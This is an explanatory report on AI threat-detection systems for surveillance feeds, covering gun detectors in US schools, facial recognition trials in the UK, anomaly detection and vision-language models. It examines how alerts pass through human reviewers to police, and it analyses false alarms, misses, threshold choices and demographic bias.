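# Acting on AI threat alerts from surveillance feeds: reliability, human over-reliance and accountability

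## How a camera feed becomes a call to the police

AI threat detection software monitors feeds from cameras, microphones and scanners for signs of danger, such as a gun in someone's hand, the sound of a shot, a person behaving oddly, or the face of someone the police want. When the software finds one of these signs, it sends an alert that a response may be needed. The responder is the guard, school staff member or police officer who acts on the alert.

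Schools in the United States are among the most prominent buyers. Their interest grew after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* cites reports that value the school security industry at up to $4 billion. The main suppliers of software that looks for guns on existing cameras are Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. ZeroEyes is used in school districts in 46 states, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, and also in hospitals, offices and houses of worship. The Las Vegas area's transit agency uses ZeroEyes in all its transit centers.

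Baltimore County, Maryland, had connected all its schools to Omnilert by the spring of 2024. The school district reports more than 7,000 cameras, while The Baltimore Banner, citing the state's inspector general for education, puts the number at 9,500 and the value of the three-year contract at $2.6 million.

The process that connects one of those cameras to a police officer has nine parts: sensor, model, confidence score, threshold, alert, human verification, notification, dispatch and encounter. Visual gun detection has all nine, so it is the best first example.

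### From the camera to the alert

The feed usually comes from a security camera the building already had, and every later step depends on what that camera captures. ZeroEyes tells customers that its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons and that, as a rule of thumb, an object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels on each side, and a pistol across a car park may well appear smaller.

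The model is a program trained on labelled pictures to recognise guns. It examines each frame, draws a box around anything that resembles a gun and labels it. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes software that finds a human body, searches for a firearm close to it, then follows both through successive frames to determine whether the person is brandishing the gun. All this takes a fraction of a second. Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection* reports that the ZeroEyes software processes more than three billion images a day, or about 35,000 a second, which is more than any person could look at.

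The model gives each detection a confidence score, such as 0.9 or 90%. The score does not necessarily equal the probability that the detection is right, though people tend to read it that way.

Somebody then has to set the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Nobody looks at images that score below it. A low threshold catches more guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas and phones. Both large vendors openly favour catching more guns. ZeroEyes puts finding the weapon ahead of reducing false alarms, reasoning that its analysts will filter them out. Omnilert, in a statement to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, called missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome". The choice is defensible, but it leaves a great deal of work to the people who review the alerts.

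### From the alert to the encounter

The next step is human verification, in which a person reviews the alert before anyone goes to respond. The reviewer is the first person to see the images. At ZeroEyes, the reviewers' screens stay blank until the software reports a gun. Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification* lists what its reviewers get: a still of the whole frame, a close-up of the supposed gun, a short video clip and a map. ZeroEyes says that an alert can, at best, leave its centre three to five seconds after detection, but warns that a slow network on the customer's site can add delay. This suggests that a reviewer may spend only a few seconds deciding whether an object in someone's hand is a gun.

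The approved alert then goes out by phone call, text message or app to a list of people. It normally includes the camera's location, the time and the picture with a box drawn on it. With Omnilert's product, the tap that confirms a threat can also call the police, lock doors, sound alarms and send a mass message, so a decision made in seconds about one picture can put a whole building into lockdown.

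A dispatcher at an emergency call centre turns a report into a short radio message for officers, and information can be lost in the process. An officer who hears "person with a gun" cannot tell whether a witness or a program detected the gun. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which is suing the company Omnilert, recommends on its page *Omnilert* that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending officers, and that they tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These recommendations come from one side's lawyers, but they address a real gap between what the person who reviewed the alert knew and what the officer knows.

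The encounter between officers and the person in the picture comes minutes later, by which time the person may have moved or put the object away. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County in October 2025, police drew guns on a student holding a bag of chips after safety staff had cancelled the alert. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. Officers have less time to think than anyone earlier in the chain, and they are the only ones who are armed.

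### Who does the checking

Vendors and customers can divide the work of verification in different ways, and the division decides who has the power to send police.

ZeroEyes sends every detection to its own operations centre, which military and police veterans staff around the clock. According to the company's leaflet on the centre, an analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving, and what risk the surroundings pose to others, using other camera angles if they exist. The centre then calls 911 directly while alerting the customer's security staff, and stays on the line with updated locations until the authorities declare the place safe. Because the analyst judges behaviour and urgency as well as identifying the object, they are making a threat assessment, a judgement that a person or situation is dangerous, remotely and without knowing the people involved.

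The company's own numbers don't show clearly how well the filter works. In Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System*, an older article, a representative says that human monitoring ensures "zero false alarms ever reach the end customer". *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), a company release in Police Magazine, reports more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023. A spokesperson described what seems to be the same total to Undark as "fake and real guns", in which case the count includes fake guns. In November 2026 an executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts that year, roughly a dozen a day, and that more than 160 had led police to apprehend someone. Fast growth could explain the higher figure, but it seems more likely that many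 of the alerts were about things other than guns, since a security man at a Las Vegas school told the station that his team hears of anything "somewhat suspicious".

Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* lists four options for who reviews an alert: the company's own monitoring centres, the customer's security centre, designated staff or a third party. A security centre can take alerts "verified or unverified", and if it takes them unverified, the customer's guard is the only check.

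Baltimore County appears to take the opposite approach to ZeroEyes. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's own safety department immediately review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They notify the county police of any alert they validate, and no one takes further action on those they cancel. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

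Baltimore County has two human checks in a row, with the vendor's first. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff look at alerts before the district does, and that the district budgets $560,000 a year for this service, about $5 a student. Consistent with this, an Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News Baltimore, in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the company had "verified and forwarded" the Kenwood picture within seconds. The inspector general found that the vendor's check removed 96% of what the software had flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

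The order of events matters more than the number of checks. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' complaint, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert, before the district's own staff had reached a decision. The inspector general found that one alert went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. Most of the fifteen had no part in the decision, but any of them could make a phone call about the alert.

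Omnilert argues that people on site can make sense of an image that would fool an outsider, such as one showing a starter pistol at track practice, a ceremonial rifle, a prop in the school play or a prank with realistic toys. An analyst in another state lacks that local knowledge but reviews alerts full time, including at night. The ZeroEyes design also gives one person the decision, and that person's centre calls the police. The Baltimore County design uses local knowledge, but it alerts many people, and any cancellation is a second message that has to reach them in time.

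### Other kinds of system

Gun detection on cameras is one product among several, and the chain changes shape from one to the next.

People walk through entry scanners at a door, and software tries to distinguish weapons from items such as laptops and keys. Unlike cameras, the scanners can find hidden objects. A guard a few steps away responds to alerts and can look in the bag, so a wrong alert usually leads to a search and some embarrassment. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes the best-known scanner. Its scanners have led to the arrest of a student with a loaded gun in his backpack, but they also missed a hunting knife that a student in Utica, New York, then used to attack a classmate in 2022. In a 2024 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products.

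Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones, so it can send an alert only after someone has fired. Older designs spread several sensors over an area and locate a shot by comparing what each one picked up. A newer design, which the firm Acoem ATD announced in Police Magazine in February 2026, uses a single sensor that analyses both the muzzle blast and the bullet's shockwave.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual events, such as a person climbing a fence or lying on a floor. An alert may show only that something is unusual, leaving the reviewer to work out whether it matters. Some products combine this method with a list of known dangers. IntelliSee, for example, offers to detect "a broad and growing range of visible threats" on existing cameras, and for drawn weapons it adds round-the-clock human verification and a route to 911.

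Face and number-plate recognition systems compare camera images with a list. They report a watchlist match when a face or plate appears to belong to a listed person or vehicle, but the match doesn't indicate what the person is doing. Police can also mount plate readers on patrol cars. The officer inside sees the match and has to verify it and respond, perhaps while driving.

Vision-language models, the newest of these tools, take images or video and answer in text. A gun detector returns a box around the suspected gun and a confidence score, whereas a vision-language model can describe a man walking towards an entrance with a long object under his coat and recommend a response. When it does both, a single piece of software has detected, described and partly assessed a possible threat before any person has looked.

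### The makers' case

The argument for using software starts from the problem that hardly anyone watches ordinary security cameras. Omnilert calls human monitoring difficult, unreliable and expensive. Guards watching many screens get tired and look away, and most cameras serve only to show afterwards what happened. Software "never blinks, never sleeps", as the company puts it, and one person can cover ten cameras or ten thousand because they only have to look when it flags something.

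A camera may also give an earlier warning than a microphone, because it can detect a drawn gun before anyone fires it. JT Wilkins, a ZeroEyes executive, made this comparison to KTNV, and his colleague Christopher Heilig told FOX 2 Detroit that in past attacks the gun was usually visible as the attacker entered the building. If he is right, the extra warning time is the time the attacker takes to walk from the door to the first victim, which could be enough to lock classrooms even if no officer is nearby.

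In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old and then shot himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun-detection software, but the company confirmed to Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera using it. Suppose a camera had detected the gun at the first shot and the alert had gone out five seconds later, within the time that ZeroEyes advertises. If the shots were evenly spaced, the student would already have fired three of the ten, and the police would still have been minutes away. Almost all of the technology's value comes from alerts sent before the first shot, and some attacks leave almost no time for one.

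It is plausible but so far unproven that these systems help when there is time to act on an alert. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that they have prevented a shooting in a real setting. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the technology's limits, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the field. The makers can point to the 160 apprehensions, though the company says an apprehension need not mean an arrest. A Baltimore County councilman says officials showed him cases where Omnilert helped to prevent bad outcomes, but he did not say what they were. School shootings are rare enough that a system could be useful for years without producing much evidence of it.

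### Four outcomes

Discussing these systems requires terms for the four ways a gun detector can be right or wrong.

| | A gun is there | No gun is there |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correctly no alert |

The miss rate is the share of cases with a gun (the left-hand column) that raise no alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a gun (the right-hand column) that do. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, and the pair of rates at a given threshold is the system's operating point. The base rate is the share of all cases the system examines that contain a gun. Precision is the share of alerts (the top row) that are correct. It matters to a responder who receives an alert, and it can be low even when the false-alarm rate is tiny, because the system examines far more cases without a gun than with one.

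People count false positives differently. Omnilert says that when the vendor handles everything, a false positive typically means that a reviewer wrongly approved a detection and set off an emergency response. By that definition, the thousands of umbrellas that reviewers reject don't count as false positives. When the customer checks the detections, Omnilert says, a false positive may come from human interpretation and not just the software. Two vendors could therefore publish false-alarm figures that measure different stages of the process.

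People also disagree about what counts as a miss. The families at Antioch believe the system missed a gun, while the company says no camera running its software had a gun in view, so there was nothing to detect. Replicas cause a similar dispute about false alarms, and Matthews notes that some of the alerts in Baltimore County involved them. An alert set off by a toy pistol is false if it is meant to report a firearm, but correct if it is meant to report only something that looks like one.

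## Object, anomaly and identity: what an alert claims

People disagree about toy guns because they interpret the same alert differently. The software detects that part of an image looks like a gun, but the guard who receives the alert is likely to conclude that somebody dangerous is in the building. The software hasn't checked whether the object is a real firearm, whether the person has a legitimate reason to hold it, or whether they intend harm, and the guard's conclusion depends on all three.

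An alert from an anomaly detector indicates that something is unusual for that place, while one from a face recognition system indicates that a passer-by resembles someone on a list. A responder may take every alert to mean that someone is dangerous. But different kinds of alerts are wrong for different reasons, so a check that catches one kind of mistake can be useless against another.

### "This looks like a gun"

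Researchers often build gun detectors on YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of models that process a whole frame in one pass. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) describes how these models work. The model divides the frame into a grid, and each cell detects any object whose centre lies inside it. The cell predicts a fixed number of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score. The model also estimates the probability of each class of object. Several boxes usually surround the same object, so a last step keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest.

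A model can only assign the classes it has learned. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025), the settings file for an early version of the detector lists only one class, "gun". Such a model has no category for clarinets or umbrellas, so it classifies everything in the frame as either a gun or background. A high score on a clarinet therefore means that its shape resembled the guns in the training pictures more than it resembled the background, not that the model compared "clarinet" with "rifle" and scored "rifle" higher.

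Small image size makes this worse. Maligireddy and colleagues shrank their pictures to 640 by 640 pixels before training. The same shrinking would reduce ZeroEyes' smallest detectable object, about 45 pixels a side in a high-definition frame, to about 15 pixels by 27. At that size, little detail is left to distinguish a pistol from a phone, though commercial products may well work at a higher resolution. Other difficulties, according to Das and colleagues, are poor light, blur, hands that cover the weapon and similar objects at odd angles. They also found that general video models, which other researchers had built to recognise actions such as walking or jumping, did badly on guns. Their own method first sorts whole clips into "gun" and "no gun", then draws boxes only in the "gun" clips. This saves computing time, but a gun in a clip wrongly sorted as "no gun" is never boxed.

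In an experiment at Rochester Institute of Technology, Maligireddy and colleagues built a weak baseline detector that mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for firearms. They took a model that already recognised common objects in photographs and trained it further on 400 images, keeping another 100 to test it. Only 50 of the 500 images were harmless scenes, so the model had seen few examples of people holding objects other than firearms. Many infrared thermometers also have a pistol grip.

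The usual measure for these models, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both finding the objects and drawing tight boxes around them. The baseline reached about 0.41 overall but only 0.15 for small objects (a separate printout in the paper gives 0.43 and 0.21). Accepting boxes that only roughly fitted the gun raised the overall figure to 0.84. This looser figure is more relevant to alerts, because a responder doesn't need the box to be exact, so the baseline was better at finding guns than its headline score suggests. It was still a small student project, whereas ZeroEyes trains on pictures of more than 100 types of firearm, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. The baseline's error rate is therefore weak evidence about commercial products, although they make the same kind of error.

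One remedy is to look at the body as well as the object. People hold guns in fairly distinctive ways, and pose software can estimate where the shoulders, elbows and wrists are. In an illustrative example from the Rochester paper, a detector mistakes a student's book for a gun without pose data but not with it. A system that checks pose only after the detector has found something can remove false alarms but can't recover a missed gun. If the system feeds pose into the detector along with the picture, the position of the arms can help it detect a gun too blurred to recognise by its shape.

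The team's final version scored 0.98 with loosely fitting boxes and 0.70 with the stricter measure. The team credits the combination of gun detection and pose, but most of the gain probably came from switching to a newer model and adding 9,000 training images. The program now uses pose to measure the distance from the hand to the centre of the gun, and prints "Threat Detected!" on the picture if that distance is less than about half the width of the gun's box. Any held gun will satisfy that rule, whether the holder is a robber, a hunter or a police officer. The paper lists distinguishing aggressors from victims as future work, so the team knew that "Threat Detected!" meant more than the program had measured.

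The same jump appears in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, 2026). The detector has three classes, for guns, knives and blunt objects, the last including wooden sticks and plastic rods. It treats any detection above the threshold as a "potential threat" and passes it on for behaviour analysis, so it could flag a caretaker carrying a broom handle. On test pictures, about 86% of the detections were right and the model found about 76% of the objects. Those pictures contained more than one weapon each on average, whereas footage of a school corridor would rarely show any.

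### "This is unusual here"

Developers can train an anomaly detector without pictures of guns, using ordinary footage from a camera to teach it what normally happens there. In one common design, the model predicts the next frame of video from the last few. Its predictions are less accurate when the scene is unfamiliar, so the gap between the predicted frame and the real one serves as the anomaly score.

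Suppose, as a simplified example, that the software measures only how fast people move along a school path. The average is 1.4 metres a second, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.3. The anomaly score is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, and the system sends an alert for scores of 3 or more. A student who sprints for the bus at 5 metres a second scores (5 − 1.4) ÷ 0.3 = 12, which triggers an alert. A man who walks towards the entrance at 1.5 metres a second with a rifle under his coat scores about 0.3, so the system sends no alert.

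Real products use many more measurements, and one of them might pick up the man's stiff walk. But the score still measures how unusual an event is, so it indicates danger only as far as unusual events are dangerous, and most aren't. Schools have burst pipes, fire drills, visiting dogs and fancy-dress days. Somebody in a wheelchair could score high on a path where the training footage showed only people on foot. The model could also miss real danger. If fights break out in a corridor every week, it may learn that fights are normal there.

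A system that flags the rarest events will also raise alerts on days when nothing bad happens anywhere. If an operator sets the threshold so that the strangest 0.1% of minutes raise an alert, each camera will produce about 1.4 alerts over the 1,440 minutes in a day. A network of 7,000 cameras, the number Baltimore County reports, would produce about 10,000 alerts a day.

Anomaly detection is still worth using because nobody can list every danger in advance, and a gun detector will miss a fire, a collapsed pensioner or a burglar with a crowbar. But rarity is a much better guide to danger in some places than others. At a fenced electricity substation at three in the morning, any person is unusual and probably shouldn't be there. In a school at lunchtime, a guard learns very little from an alert that something is unusual. The model also learns what is normal in a particular place, so it may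 fail when someone moves it to another camera.

Some developers instead train models on labelled clips of fights, robberies and accidents. An alert then means that the footage resembles past incidents. This approach is closer to object detection and has similar weaknesses.

### "This is a listed person"

Live facial recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office.

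The software first finds a face and checks that it is large and frontal enough to use. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. The software compares this template with that of every face on the watchlist and scores each pair for similarity. If the highest score is above the threshold, officers get an alert showing the two pictures side by side. Officers may make mistakes of their own when they compare the pictures.

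Each comparison between a passer-by's face and a listed face can produce a false match. If two different people score above the threshold with probability *p*, someone who is not on a list of *N* faces gets a false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very nearly *N* × *p* when *p* is tiny. If *C* such people walk past, the expected number of false alerts is about *C* × *N* × *p*. Making either the list or the crowd ten times larger therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts.

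Real values for *p* come from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, about 400 actors and police cadets walked among the public past police cameras in London and Cardiff, roughly ten times each. The laboratory later ran the recorded video through recognition software with a list of about 180,000 police custody photographs. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police use. At the default threshold, the software recognised listed people on 89% of their walks. Mansfield estimated that it would give one false alert per 6,000 people with a list of 10,000 faces, or one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000. The figures for an earlier version were about 72% and one in 1,000.

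The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) repeats the test with a competing product on the same video. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, Corsight also recognised 89%. The laboratory counted seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks against the full list, which puts *p* at about one in 100 million. At that rate, checking the 38,000 people who passed the cameras on the busiest day in Oxford Street against a list of 18,000 faces would involve 684 million comparisons and produce about seven false alerts. With 1,800 faces on the list, the same crowd would produce less than one.

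The threshold changes these numbers a great deal. The last column below applies the laboratory's estimated rates to that same crowd.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts per person, 18,000 faces on the list | False alerts in a crowd of 38,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | about 46 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | about 20 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | about 7 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | about 2 |

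An average rate doesn't show how unevenly false alerts are distributed. Only three people set off the seven false alerts at 55, and the laboratory's group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her ten walks. She presumably looked like somebody in the custody photographs. The risk of a false match is close to zero for most people, but someone who closely resembles a person on the list faces a very high risk each time they walk down the street.

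The 89% probably overstates how well the system would perform in ordinary use. The participants' watchlist photographs were sharp, police-style portraits taken on the same day as the walks, whereas a real watchlist contains old pictures of people who have since aged or grown a beard. The organisers also asked participants not to look down at their phones. Even under these conditions, Mansfield found that on the busiest day NeoFace recognised people under 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller people on 91%, apparently because other pedestrians hid the shorter ones.

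Corsight's software recognised a much smaller share of listed people in a field trial. Researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford, Essex, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the list, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the threshold as 55, the same as in the laboratory's headline result. False matches were extremely rare in both studies, but because the system can miss people on the list, an officer should not take the absence of an alert as proof that none of them has walked by.

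### Differences between groups

In both laboratory tests, false matches disproportionately affected Black participants when the threshold was low. With NeoFace at its lowest threshold, 0.56, 33 participants had a false match and 22 of them were Black, though Black participants made 29% of the walks. With Corsight at a threshold of 45, the false match rate against the full list was 3.5% for Black participants, 0.7% for Asian participants and 0.1% for white participants. At a threshold of 50, with a list of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expects a false alert for about one in 375 Black women. Police guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000.

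At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the software equitable. This is weak evidence of fairness, because only three people were falsely matched, too few to reveal a difference if one exists. None of the three was white, and neither was anyone NeoFace falsely matched at its default threshold, although about two-fifths of the participants were white. The safest conclusion is that a high threshold makes false matches rare for everybody, which matters more to a passer-by than whether the few that remain are spread evenly across groups.

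Essex Police (2026) went further and wrote that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is reasonable at 55 and above but not at 50 and below, where the laboratory found significant differences.

BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces on London's streets in a year with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about ten alerts. Mansfield's rate of one in 6,000 would have produced about 500, so the force presumably used stricter settings, shorter watchlists or better software. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

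Whether that is right depends on who walked past. If half the faces had belonged to Black people, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter had, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. This calculation treats the alerts as unrelated, which they may not be. The make-up of the watchlist also matters. If it contains many young Black men, young Black men who pass the camera could be mistaken for more of the people on it, even if the software is equally good with every group.

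The system also correctly recognises some groups more often than others. The Cambridge researchers found that it was more likely to identify men than women, and more likely to identify Black participants than others. The people recognised are on the list, so they aren't falsely accused, but a white person on the same list is more likely to walk past unnoticed. Liberty Investigates reports that Essex Police paused its deployments over possible accuracy and bias risks. The force resumed them in April 2026.

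The largest gaps appear when police use the technology differently, to search a database for the face of an unknown suspect after a crime. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower threshold, the laboratory found false match rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police could face the same pressure to lower the threshold on a live system, where false matches lead to an officer stopping someone on the street.

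### Hard cases

A camera records only the surface of an object, so a pistol and a good plastic copy can produce the same pixels. More training won't help much, because the two differ in material, which the camera doesn't record. Telling them apart takes the kind of local knowledge that Omnilert says people on site have.

**A plain-clothes officer's pistol** is a real gun, so even the stronger claim is true, but the person carrying it is there to help. Something similar happened at Antioch High School, where Omnilert's software sent no alert about the attacker but then flagged the weapons of the police who arrived. WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company behind* quotes the company offering these detections as proof that the system worked. The system did detect those guns, but a responder who reads "gun detected, cafeteria" during an attack needs to know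 whose gun it is, and the picture may not make that clear if the officer is wearing a jacket and jeans.

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes sent police to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The police report, as The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes it, mentions a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student hiding with classmates in the band room. The boy, who was dressed as a military character from a film for a Christmas-themed day, said he hadn't realised how he was holding his clarinet.

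A human reviewer at ZeroEyes had approved the alert. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of the company, told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school", and said the image strongly resembled a shooter about to do something bad. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) adds that the boy wore a tactical vest, a detail the principal's letter to families left out. A parent who supports the technology complained that the omission made the system look sillier than it was.

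She has a point, and Alaimo is partly right too. Sending police can be reasonable given what a picture shows, even if the picture turns out to be misleading. But the claim that there was a gun was false, and "he looked like a shooter" is a different claim, a threat assessment based on the clothes and the stance. If a company counts an alert as correct whenever the person looked threatening, it will record very few false alarms. The case also shows a limit of the pose method. Body position helps when somebody holds a book in the usual way, but the boy's arms and shoulders were positioned like a rifleman's, so pose data would probably have raised the score.

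Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, argued in the same article that a reviewer who has seconds to decide and knows that lives may be at stake will lean towards calling the object a weapon. Alaimo largely agrees, but thinks school officials want reviewers to lean that way. The principal's letter asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which makes little sense as a response if the boy was telling the truth.

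An alert can identify the right person and still be wrong because the watchlist is out of date. Suppose a court withdraws a woman's warrant on Monday, but the police are still using a list they compiled on Sunday when she walks past a camera on Tuesday. The software matches her face correctly, so the alert would count as a success in an accuracy test. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, and neither would having an officer carefully compare the two photographs, because they show the same woman. The only useful check is to look up the warrant again before anyone stops her. The same thing can happen with a number plate if the police recover a stolen car and nobody removes it from the list.

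A current watchlist isn't a list of dangerous people either. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes live facial recognition, says that most of the people flagged by the Metropolitan Police that year were not wanted for arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Both claims can be true, and an officer who receives a match needs to know why the person is on the list, since the reason could be a rape investigation or something that calls for only a conversation.

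The school district and Omnilert give somewhat different accounts of why the company's software missed the Antioch attack. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reports that a district spokesman said the student was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. If the district is right, the gun may have been in the picture but too small to recognise, which is a failure of detection, whereas Omnilert's account puts the failure in the choice of cameras. A wounded student, Antonyous Henin, is suing the company. The district has since put the software on more cameras, and Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends using every eligible camera where feasible.

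On either account, the lack of an alert gave no information about most of the building. Staff who believe that "the cameras" detect guns may take no alert to mean that there is no gun, even though three-quarters of the cameras weren't being used to detect them.

Full coverage might not have given an earlier warning. Omnilert understands that the gun stayed hidden until the shooting, so an object detector had nothing to find before then. An anomaly detector would have had nothing unusual to flag in a student walking to the cafeteria around lunchtime. A watchlist would have flagged him only if the school had put him on it. According to Undark, he had a history of violence and threats and had recently been suspended for threatening someone with a box cutter, but the school had let him return. Henin told WPLN News that he had noticed the student in the cafeteria, thought he needed support and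 decided to help him.

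## Written assessments and advice from vision-language models

None of the detectors described so far could have judged, as Henin did, that a student needed support, because that requires interpreting the whole scene, not just an object, a movement or a face. Security companies now sell vision-language models as a way to interpret whole scenes from camera footage.

If a camera films a man in a car park at two in the morning, an object detector draws a box around him and labels it "person". A vision-language model might instead send the guard this message: "A man in a red jacket is trying car doors. He appears to be looking for one to steal from. Call the police." If the message is true, it is far more useful than the box. But the camera gives direct evidence only that the man is trying car doors, not that he intends to steal or that the guard should call the police.

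### Three claims in one message

The description covers what the camera can record, in this case a man in a red jacket touching one door handle after another. The interpretation is what this is taken to mean, here that he wants to steal. The recommendation is what the guard should do. A gun detector supplies only a very short description, so people have to interpret it and decide what to do.

Each part can be wrong while the other two are right.

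| Wrong part | What is really happening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The man is a thief and the police should come, but his jacket is brown and the street lights make it look red | Officers stop somebody else in a red jacket |
| Interpretation | The man is trying car doors, but he has dementia and is looking for his own car | He does need help, but the officers arrive expecting a thief |
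| Recommendation | The man is a thief, but he left before the guard read the message | Officers rush to an empty car park when a routine report would have done |

The guard also has to check each part differently. The guard can check most of the description by watching the clip. The interpretation depends on facts outside the frame, such as who owns the cars. The recommendation depends on how far away the police are, who else is nearby and how much harm a mistaken call could do. A guard who watches the clip, sees a man trying car doors and approves the whole message has checked only the description.

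Home cameras already send written alerts to many people. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes some that were wrong. A woman in Houston was at work when her camera reported that her neighbour's house was on fire. It had mistaken the brake lights of the neighbour's car for flames. A camera in Florida reported a brown bear in the yard, but it was the owner sweeping up in brown clothes.

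A man in Maine tested his camera by staring into it while wearing a horror-film clown mask. The alert reported that a person was standing on the porch and looking around. This was accurate but omitted the mask, the detail a resident would most want to know, and the alert gave no sign that anything was missing.

A newspaper picks stories like these because they are funny, so the stories show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often. A co-founder of Wyze, which made the Houston camera, said the descriptions are usually accurate and improving. Neither he nor the spokesman for Ring, Amazon's camera brand, gave an error rate.

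### What context can add

The argument for using vision-language models is that many threats can't be recognised from an object alone. A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, so it can describe clarinets, band practice and fancy dress, which a detector trained only on guns can't. It could have described the boy in Oviedo as a student in costume with an instrument, or as a man in a tactical vest with a rifle, which is roughly how the human reviewer at ZeroEyes interpreted the picture. At Antioch, a description that mentioned police uniforms would have let responders know that the cameras were detecting police officers' guns.

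Users can also describe in plain words an event that no detector has been trained to recognize. SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces AI Video Agent Eeva to Expand Cloud-Based Security Capabilities* (2026) describes a British security firm that uses Eeva at charging stations for electric cars. The firm wants alerts about people who steal the charging cables but not about drivers who use them. In both cases a person handles a cable next to a car, so a list of the objects in the picture wouldn't distinguish theft from normal use. The article reports lower costs for replacing equipment but not how many thefts the system caught or missed.

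Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *VESSI*. They tested four fairly small, older models on 950 videos of crimes and accidents, almost 34 hours of footage. They took one frame from each second of video and asked the model whether the frame showed the type of incident in that video, such as a fight. The most selective model, Qwen2.5-VL, flagged at least one frame in 67% of the videos. It processed the footage in about 15% of its running time.

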